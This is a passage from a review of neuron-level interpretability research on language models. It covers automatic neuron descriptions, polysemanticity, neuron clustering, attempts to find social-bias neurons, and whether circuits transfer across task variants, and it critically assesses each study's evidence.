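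A circuit can pass the equivalence or independence test because the dataset is too small to show a difference that exists. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. They also found that removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced the missing activations with those from altered prompts. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

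Significance tests also can't choose between sets of neurons that all pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate problem from chance results, because more data makes each estimate more precise but can still leave several explanations that fit equally well. It recommends that researchers report all of these explanations and use more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

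## From a sufficient set to an explanation a person can read

A set of neurons can pass all of these tests and still be only a list of layer and index numbers. To make the list readable, researchers usually give each neuron a short description, such as the "Bible verses" label in Transluce's Monitor. Language models now write most of these descriptions, because 458,752 neurons are too many for people to read examples for each one.

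### How a neuron gets its description

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method that most later work follows, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, refined it and applied it to every neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Run the model on a million chats and a large sample of web text, and save the short passages on which the neuron has its highest activations. Save the most negative activations separately and describe them too.
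2. Show 10 to 20 of these passages to a second model, with the most active tokens marked, and have it propose 25 descriptions.
3. Give each description to a third model, called the simulator. It sees the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and keep the description with the highest one.

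Proposing many descriptions for a neuron helps because most are poor. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

The database cost about $21,000, or roughly 5 cents per neuron. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description to raise its score. With a different simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions therefore seem at least as good as the expert's, but the score depends heavily on the simulator.

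The test texts also make a description look more complete than it is. For each neuron, 20 of the 25 passages have very high activations and five are random. But a neuron can contribute to an output when its activation is well below its maximum. Choi and colleagues found neurons with high attribution scores whose activations were outside the range the descriptions covered, so a description may not apply to the prompt being studied. They also saw "bible" neurons activate on text unrelated to the Bible, which is another reason to doubt the biblical explanation of the 9.8 and 9.11 mistake.

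### One neuron, several meanings

Even the highest activations can suggest the wrong concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have had a clear and apparently well-supported description of the neuron.

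To find out how common this is, they collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and showed annotators sets of ten. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, and others contained random sentences. A third kind contained the highest-scoring sentences for a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of all the neurons. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether the sentences were random. Two people looked at each set:

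| Ten sentences chosen by | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest score for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns differed between datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. At least one annotator also saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, so people are prone to finding meaningless patterns.

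Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to this tendency and partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction therefore often come from the same cluster and have something in common. Similarly, Italy's northernmost towns are mostly German-speaking and Norway's are mostly fishing communities, but "north" means neither.

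These "neurons" are output coordinates, which is probably why random directions did just as well. The illusion could be weaker for MLP neurons. Some of BERT's coordinates did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, but almost never in all four.

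### Checking descriptions against the model

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's descriptions in two ways. They first sampled 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the 0.6% with the best descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things that it covers. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and checked whether the description covered that text. This gives two measures:

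Precision = share of the text covered by the description on which the neuron is active

Recall = share of the text on which the neuron is active that the description covers

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". The recall figure is a bit harsh, because any activation above zero counts as active, however small. Precision doesn't have this problem, and the descriptions aren't very reliable by that measure, since they are wrong about roughly a third of what they cover.

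A description can score highly despite this because the tests contain so little random text. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The passages with the highest activations all contain "2000", so the description fits them perfectly. Only a random passage containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If 1% of passages contain it, a test with five random passages has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including at least one. Choi and colleagues also use five random passages, so their scores have the same weakness.

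The second test was causal. Huang and colleagues selected neurons by how well the relevant description scored, then replaced their activations with those from a different prompt. For neurons with descriptions about locations, one of the prompts was "The capital of Canada is". If the model uses these neurons to represent the country, copying their activations from the same sentence about another country should make it give that country's capital. On most tasks, the selected neurons changed the answer no more often than random neurons did. They did somewhat better only on numbers.

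The descriptions failed to identify the neurons that mattered. Picking the neurons whose activations correlated best with the relevant words worked far better than picking them by description. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for describing neurons. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it's hard to say whether "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne. They suggest that a programming language might work better.

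### Describing what a neuron adds

The early descriptions covered only what activates a neuron, but a neuron's effect on the output depends on the vector it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron there promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's description in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention John.

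Newer methods therefore also show the describing model which tokens a neuron promotes and suppresses. This allows labels like "say a capital", which would be hard to guess from the input alone.

Descriptions can now also help people find neurons that have the intended effect. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using each neuron's description, top passages and promoted tokens. Steering with these neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results are much more encouraging than the causal results for GPT-2 XL, although the models, tasks and selection methods all differ.

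### Neurons or learned features

Better descriptions can't help much if the neurons mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such "polysemantic" neurons that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to learned features instead.

Some of the most direct evidence for this view comes from Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They gave Gemma-2-2B 100 questions about capitals, such as "The capital of the state containing Burlington is". For each question, they took the neurons with the highest attribution scores and had a language model describe them and sort the descriptions into groups relevant to the question. They did the same with features from transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP block using rarely active units. The language model placed 60.2% of the features in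 a group, but only 21.6% of the neurons. For the Burlington question, it found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because Patel and colleagues included about 148 neurons per question but only 45 features. The neuron list so probably contains more items of little relevance. Similar numbers ended up in groups (32 neurons and 27 features), but a reader who starts from the neurons has to look through over a hundred others that didn't fit into any group.

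Cammarata, by contrast, argues that researchers misread the original evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers who first studied the model could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If so, the neurons were hard to interpret mostly because of design problems that newer networks don't have. A result from an image model is only indirect evidence about language models, though.

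For language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, grouped the occasions when a neuron is active by the role it plays in the surrounding circuit. Most neurons have only one role. To test how many neurons a model needs at each token, they used a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP sub-blocks, and kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-blocks of each layer. This raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

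Because this figure comes from a single model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs to stay within the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons per token.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This may be the most relevant result for explaining a single output.

 

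A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated things across a large body of text and still do only one thing on a particular prompt. This would explain how both sides can have good evidence. The reader of a circuit needs to know what each neuron does on that prompt, so a fixed label may be the wrong way to describe it.

The choice of prompts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people want interpretability partly to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Neurons that are easy to read on ordinary text might be harder to read in those situations.

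Neurons also have the advantage of involving no reconstruction error, and the agreement experiments showed that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features. But even if every neuron is readable, a list of several hundred descriptions explains little.

### From hundreds of neurons to a short account

For the Dallas question, researchers had shortened the list by picking 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate this step by grouping neurons that do similar things on a set of related prompts. They first compute an input profile and an output profile for each neuron on each prompt. If *h* is the neuron's activation and *x*ᵢ is the vector for input token *i*, then:

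Input attribution of token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*h*/∂*x*ᵢ

The input profile estimates how much each word in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile gives the neuron's usual attribution score for each of the five most likely answers. Unlike ordinary descriptions, these profiles can capture long-range effects. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens account for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

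They then measure how similar two neurons' input profiles are (*A*) and how similar their output profiles are (*C*), with negative similarities counted as zero. They combine the two using the harmonic mean:

Similarity = 2*AC* / (*A* + *C*)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so that *A* is 0.9, but affect the answer in quite different ways, so that *C* is 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. If one neuron promotes the answers that the other suppresses, the similarity is zero. The researchers average the similarities over prompts, then use a standard clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups. They choose the number of groups themselves, in this case 64.

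With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. But the groups weren't sharply separated. They scored 0.19 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means compact and well-separated groups.

Language models then describe each group's two profiles, and a simulator scores the descriptions. On eight groups assembled by hand, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 versus 0.78), and the automatic descriptions of outputs scored higher (0.81 versus 0.65). The automatic scores are probably a little too high, because they are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same kind of score.

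Ablation is a better test of whether the groups mean what their labels suggest. On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both results fit the labels and agree with the earlier account based on hand-picked neurons.

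The researchers ablated 25 groups on this question, and ablating any except these two left "Austin" at about 88% or higher. Some of the other 23 had labels with no obvious connection to a question about Dallas, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". Others may matter but have substitutes, which ablating one group at a time can't reveal. The experiment also didn't test whether the two important groups would be enough without the rest.

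Arora and colleagues also tried the method on a case where nobody had already worked out the circuit. In their tests, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses to a prompt about forgotten pills. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, but it also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Across variants of the prompt, harmful advice was less common when this group had a higher attribution score, which supports the label with evidence from the unedited model.

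The label of another group, "urgent medication reminders", was less helpful. The group's 51 neurons act mainly at the last token before the response, and Arora and colleagues think they handle following instructions in general. Ablating them eliminated the harmful advice, which, given the label, could suggest that the model has a mechanism specifically for medication.

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a language model sorts the descriptions into groups without using any profiles. With transcoder features, this method produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, on 97 of the 100 capital questions. Suppressing these groups generally made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

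They also measured readability by giving a language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, only one of which belonged to the group. The model picked the right one 83% of the time for automatic groups about the same size as the human ones, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random groups.

On addition problems, this score was even higher, at 87%, but the groups explained almost nothing about how the model adds. Earlier work had found that models use one pathway for the exact last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer, but only 12 of the 1,885 group labels described any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others identified symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign" or a particular digit.

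## Whether a few neurons account for a model's social bias

Several research groups have looked for the neurons behind a model's social bias, usually hoping to switch them off. In this research, a model is biased if its output differs when only a term for a social group changes. For example, in *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for a car, and changed only the seller's name. The model suggested higher offers to sellers whose names Americans associate with white people than to sellers whose names they associate with Black people.

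Switching off a small set of neurons often lowers a bias score. But a score can fall for reasons other than the removal of a bias, so the drop is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from than it might seem.

### Gender in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied prompts like "The nurse said that" in GPT-2. They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Then they replaced the profession with a word that has a definite gender:

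| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Their method, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which also affects their health. Part of the drug's effect then goes through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treat the change of word as the drug and a neuron as the aspirin, which gives three quantities:

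- The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio when "man" replaces "nurse". Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The direct effect is the change when "man" replaces "nurse" but the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the neuron gets the value it has for "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.5.

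Vig and colleagues averaged each neuron's indirect effect over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. They then swapped the values of the highest-ranked neurons together, adding 96 at a time. In GPT-2 small, swapping about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of swapping all of them.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds that gender bias is concentrated in a small part of the model, because the "neurons" here are coordinates of the vector at the profession word, including its initial embedding, not MLP neurons. GPT-2 small has 13 such vectors, each with 768 coordinates. Swapping all 768 coordinates of the embedding is the same as changing the word, so 7.7% of the coordinates must give the full effect in any model of this shape. The 4% is about half of that, and 57% of the coordinates in it come from the embedding and the first layer.

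Vig and colleagues also found that the indirect effects of individual neurons summed to only 4.0, compared with 112 for all the neurons together, and concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects. The gap could be partly an artefact of using ratios. Ten neurons that each raise the ratio by 60%, regardless of the others, have separate effects that sum to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, for an effect of 109.

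A more basic difficulty is that "he" is the right pronoun after "The man said that". If the model had no stereotype about nurses and gave a ratio of exactly 1, the total effect would still be about 12. The neurons with the largest indirect effects may therefore carry ordinary knowledge about the word "man", not just a stereotype about nurses.

### Claims about a handful of neurons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, looked for much smaller sets, this time of MLP neurons, in BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. They filled 17 templates with different adjectives and groups, giving 193,800 prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is [MASK]", where the model has to fill in the missing word. Their score is integrated gradients applied to the gap between two groups:

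Gap score = *h* × (average of ∂|P(group 1) − P(group 2)| / ∂*h* as the activation goes from 0 to *h*)

Neurons that raise the likelihood of both groups equally don't affect the gap, as with the logit difference. Liu and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 20% of the top neuron's. In BERT, this left an average of 1.1 neurons for gender, 14.6 for ethnicity, and fewer than four for most other categories.

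They then set these neurons to zero and tested the models on StereoSet, a benchmark of three-sentence sets. One set contains "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and two copies that replace "soft" with "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a higher probability to the stereotype than to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it gives a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to the nonsensical one.

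| Model and edit | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, intact | 56.9 | 87.3 |
| BERT, gap neurons zeroed | 52.8 | 86.6 |
| BERT, all neurons important for either group zeroed | 51.0 | 31.5 |
| RoBERTa, intact | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa, gap neurons zeroed | 57.4 | 91.4 |
| RoBERTa, all neurons important for either group zeroed | 53.8 | 30.6 |

The edit with the best stereotype score also badly damaged the model. A model that picks sentences at random gets a perfect score of 50. Random picking is unlikely to explain the result for the gap neurons, because the language score changed little, but this doesn't test whether the model lost facts about the groups.

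The gap neurons seem to contribute to the bias but account for only part of it. One test used a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had already retrained to be less biased. Zeroing the neurons reduced the gap between "female" and "male" after negative adjectives by only 23%, even on the kind of template used to select them. Doubling their activations increased the gap by 29%. Changing random neurons had very little effect.

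The neurons also varied with the groups and the type of adjective in the template, so they weren't general bias neurons. For ethnicity in BERT, different templates about the same pair of groups and the same type of adjective shared, on average, about 11 of 14.6 neurons. When the groups or the type of adjective changed, the sets shared an average of 0.3 neurons.

Other researchers have reported similar successes in larger models. Ma and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* (2024) as evidence that, in some contexts, very few neurons contribute to biased outputs and removing them can make a model fairer. In *NEAT* (2025), removing 11 "male" neurons left a model's preferences split 282 to 279, and removing 11 "female" neurons gave a split of 281 to 280. These nearly even splits could mean that the model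 had become fair or that it could no longer tell the two options apart.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) has a better control, comparing neurons chosen by attribution in Llama-3.1 with 50 random selections for each type of stereotype. The chosen neurons gave stereotype scores closer to 50 and higher language scores for every type except professions, where the language score was slightly lower. The comparison makes it unlikely that any small disturbance would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show what information the chosen neurons carry.

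### Other benchmarks, groups and settings

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a fairly demanding test of whether bias neurons work outside the data used to find them. They used a version of the gap score to choose neurons on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and its counterpart about men. They then set these neurons to zero and tested three chat models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about short situations, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

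They used BBQ questions where the text doesn't say which of two people did something, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is:

Bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of the other answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

For example, if a model answers "unknown" 40% of the time and 80% of its other answers fit the stereotype, its score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Knowledge score before | Knowledge score after |
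|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The neurons clearly affect answers on a different benchmark with a different format, so the effect isn't only due to testing on the prompts used to select them. Neurons chosen by how selectively they activate on biased text had a much smaller effect, lowering the score by 1% to 20%.

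The largest reduction in bias, 85% in Llama, came with the largest drop in knowledge test scores. The tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25%, so Llama lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Some of the reduction in bias could come from the model understanding the questions less well, because the bias score also falls to zero if a model picks one of the two people at random or always answers "unknown". Gemma and Olmo had smaller drops in test scores, but about three quarters of their bias remained.

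Gamboa and colleagues also selected 500 neurons separately for each type of bias in each language. Any two types shared between 11% and 81% of their neurons, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 0.1%. They suggest that biases about gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent other biases. But some of the shared neurons may just help with the format of the prompts, which all ask the model to fill in a blank with one word. The neurons are mostly in the last layers, at least in Llama, which fits this explanation. Different languages shared fewer neurons, from 7% to 31%, which would also make sense if many of the neurons promote particular words.

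Ma and colleagues tested transfer between everyday requests for advice. They measured the racial gap as the difference between the average answers for Black-associated and white-associated names, divided by the standard deviation. They looked for units that were among the most important for Black-associated names but not for white-associated ones, and zeroed them. The results are for questions about what to pay for ten products:

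| Where the zeroed units came from | Average racial gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing zeroed | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 |
| Other subjects, such as finance and leisure | −0.37 |

Selecting units and testing them on the same product nearly eliminated the gap, but units selected on other subjects removed only 37% of it. Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly context-specific and that there is no universal "bias neuron".

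Their conclusion may well be right, but the comparison exaggerates the evidence for it. They counted units as general only if they appeared in the lists for all the other products or subjects, so the general sets were smaller. Zeroing fewer units would probably do less even if the bias worked the same way everywhere. Comparing sets of equal size would help separate these explanations.

Every set for a single product contained far more than a handful of neurons. Ma and colleagues took the top 40% of units for Black-associated names, counting units in attention as well as in the MLP blocks, and left out any that were also in the top 35% for white-associated names. This leaves at least 5% of all the units, which is tens of thousands in a model of this size. Nearly all the edited model's answers were still plausible prices, but this doesn't show whether it had stopped treating the names differently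 or had become worse at recognising some of them.

Hiring is a more realistic test because a model's judgement could affect someone's chances of getting a job. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models which seemed fair in simple evaluations showed race and gender biases of up to 12% once the prompt included details such as the company's culture or an instruction to be selective. The paper's proposed edit changes directions in the model's activations instead of single neurons, so it isn't evidence for or against small sets of neurons. But the hiring results suggest that an edit which lowers a StereoSet score could remove one expression of a bias and leave others intact.

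### Did the edit remove a bias or knowledge?

The problem with "The man said that" in the GPT-2 study also affects later work. A model needs to link "woman" with "she", and the neurons it uses for this might be the same ones that link "nurse" with "she". To test this, Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, used integrated gradients to rank neurons on stereotyped prompts, such as one asking for the gender of "the nurturing person". They zeroed the top 50 neurons, then tested the model on new stereotyped prompts and on factual ones, such as "The female person wished that".

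For each prompt they compared the probabilities of the expected gender, the other gender and a neutral word such as "person" or "they". The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Prompts | Neurons | Expected gender | Other gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Intact | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped | 50 zeroed | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual | Intact | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
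| Factual | 50 zeroed | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

After the edit, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell by about 21 percentage points, which would count as a success on many bias tests. But almost all of the lost probability went to the neutral word, and the other gender became less likely too. Dividing the averages shows that the model favoured the stereotyped gender over the other by 2.3 to 1 before the edit and 2.0 to 1 after it. On the factual prompts, its preference for the right gender fell from 12.8 to 1 to 6.5 to 1. The edit therefore weakened the model's knowledge of gender more than it weakened the stereotype.

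Someone who wants the model to say "they" about a nurse might reasonably consider the first result an improvement. But it is poor evidence that the 50 neurons are the source of the stereotype, since they seem to carry information about gender more generally. On StereoSet, the same edit lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by only 2.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. A researcher using only that benchmark would have missed the damage to factual knowledge.

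Veloso and Schütze found the same overlap in circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype was completely faithful on the task of predicting gender from a pronoun. They tested two fairly small models, only in English, but their results are a good reason to test factual knowledge whenever an edit appears to remove a bias.

With other groups, the method of selecting neurons can make it even harder to separate knowledge from bias. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) ranked neurons by how much their activations changed between prompts such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". Any neuron that represents religion should respond to this change, including one that helps the model answer a question about Ramadan. The ranking also does not distinguish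 neurons that push towards a stereotype from those that push against it.

Martra and colleagues zeroed up to 40 of the top neurons in three models with up to 3 billion parameters. This reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others, and the effect could reverse as they zeroed more neurons. They attribute this to the zeroed set containing neurons that push in opposite directions, and suggest taking each neuron's direction into account. The neurons affect how a model treats social groups, but they aren't "bias neurons" in the sense that removing them removes the bias.

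Martra and colleagues also report that Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.5% of its general abilities when they zeroed up to 40 neurons, and conclude that bias and ability depend on separable circuits. This is weak evidence, because 40 neurons are less than 0.031% of the model's MLP neurons, and zeroing 40 random ones would probably also do little damage. A narrower test, such as questions about the religions in the prompts, would be more informative.

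*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) describes a method that aims to reduce bias by strengthening neurons. It uses attribution to find neurons that carry knowledge about bias, then amplifies them whenever the model runs. If this works, it presumably helps the model recognise and avoid a stereotype while leaving the neurons that produce the stereotype in place. A lower bias score after an intervention therefore doesn't imply that the intervention changed the neurons that produce the bias.

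To call a set of neurons the source of a bias, a researcher would also need to test whether the set is sufficient to produce it, and zeroing or amplifying the set doesn't test that. For "The nurse said that", the researcher could give the other MLP neurons the values they have for "The person said that" and see whether the model still prefers "she". They would also need to check that the set isn't just carrying the word "nurse" forward, for example by asking the model what a nurse does. If zeroing the set left some of the preference for "she", other neurons or attention heads might be producing it too, since several sets can often produce the same behaviour.

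## Whether the same neurons explain other prompts and tasks

Ma and colleagues' edits for racial bias worked best on the product used to choose the units and less well on other subjects. Any set of neurons could have this problem. Researchers who find the neurons behind one answer usually want to explain something more general, such as how the model adds or recalls capitals. How general an explanation they can give depends on which other prompts the set also works for.

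Suppose a researcher finds a set of neurons using questions like "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" They could test it on four kinds of new prompt, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

| What changes | Example | Claim that success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers | What is the sum of 31 and 12? | The set helps the model answer questions built like this one |
| The wording | How much is 31 plus 12? | The set helps it add when someone asks in English |
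| The surface form | 31 + 12 = | The set helps it add however someone writes the problem |
| The task | What month is six months after August? | The model uses the set wherever it needs to add |

Papers that report success on held-out prompts have often tested only new prompts of the same types as the originals. Arora and colleagues tested their 200 agreement neurons on new sentences of the same four types, so their result applies to those types, not to verb agreement in general. The edited prompts in WASD go a little further, but they are all versions of one original prompt.

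### Precision and recall

Even on the right kind of prompt, "the set works" can mean two things. If a set "acts" on a prompt when it passes some causal test there, then:

Precision = share of the prompts on which the set acts that involve the behaviour

Recall = share of the prompts involving the behaviour on which the set acts

(Huang and colleagues used the same two terms for descriptions of neurons. Here they apply to the neurons themselves.)

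Suppose 1,000 prompts end in "an", and a group of neurons passes on 200 of them and on one prompt that doesn't. Its precision is 200 / 201, or 99.5%, but its recall is only 20%. Someone who looked only at the prompts where the group passed would see "an" in all but one, and might wrongly conclude that the group handles "an" in general.

The real "an" group has very high precision, but it doesn't cover set phrases like "to give you an", which the model can complete without the group. These count as misses if the behaviour is defined as predicting a word that fits after "an", but not if it is defined as using "an" to rule out words that don't fit. Shilov and colleagues point out that most behaviours have less clear boundaries than this one, so measuring recall takes manual work that is hard to scale. Their main search also tested a group on a prompt only if at least one of the group's neurons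 ranked in the top five of its layer on that prompt, so it would miss prompts where a group matters but none of its neurons ranks that high.

### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

The usual way to study a task is to write many prompts for it, average the attribution scores over all of them, and look for one circuit. This only makes sense if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption with 32 variants of four tasks:

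- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (7 variants)
- remembering which object is in which box (17 variants)
- addition (5 variants)
- continuing a repeated sequence of names (3 variants)

For example, one variant of the first task replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and eight variants of the box task differ only in which of eight boxes the question is about. For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts from each comparable variant. The models were GPT-2 small and the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

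They compared each borrowed circuit with the circuit found on the variant itself:

Shortfall = faithfulness of the variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the borrowed circuit

A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got from resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Here are some of the scores:

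| Model | Circuit found on | Tested on | Borrowed circuit | Own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | First box | Eighth box | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | Eighth box | First box | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Llama | Two names | Three names | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Llama | Three names | Two names | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Names | "Person X" | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama | "Person X" | Names | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Llama | "10 + 50 =" | "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" | 1.00 | 0.97 |
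| Llama | "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" | "10 + 50 =" | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The circuit for three names also works for two, but the circuit for two names does badly on three. This may be because the harder version needs everything the easier one needs, and more. A one-way failure is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two separate mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues apply that interpretation only to the seven pairs that failed both ways.

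The counts make transfer look rarer than it is, because any detectable shortfall counts as a failure, however small. Two of the five addition pairs count as one-way failures, although no borrowed addition circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. Among the seven pairs that failed in both directions, one borrowed circuit still scored 0.92. However, the criterion ignores overshooting, so the 1.22 in the table counts as a success.

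The overlap between circuits is also less informative than it seems. Pairs that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 54% (measured as for the refusal rows), compared with 45% for pairs that failed both ways. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 58%, so much of the difference between circuits comes from the choice of prompts, even when the task is the same.

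A more serious problem is that a circuit can score well on a whole dataset by combining several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal numbers and found a single circuit in Llama for the mixture. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found on each task separately. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. About 28% of the mixed circuit's connections were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the box circuit, and 2% were in neither. High faithfulness across a varied dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism on every prompt.

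Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by what happens inside the model rather than by tasks that people define in advance. For each prompt, their method lists the connections that account for 99% of the total attribution. It then compresses each list to 20 numbers, groups similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and finds a circuit for each group.

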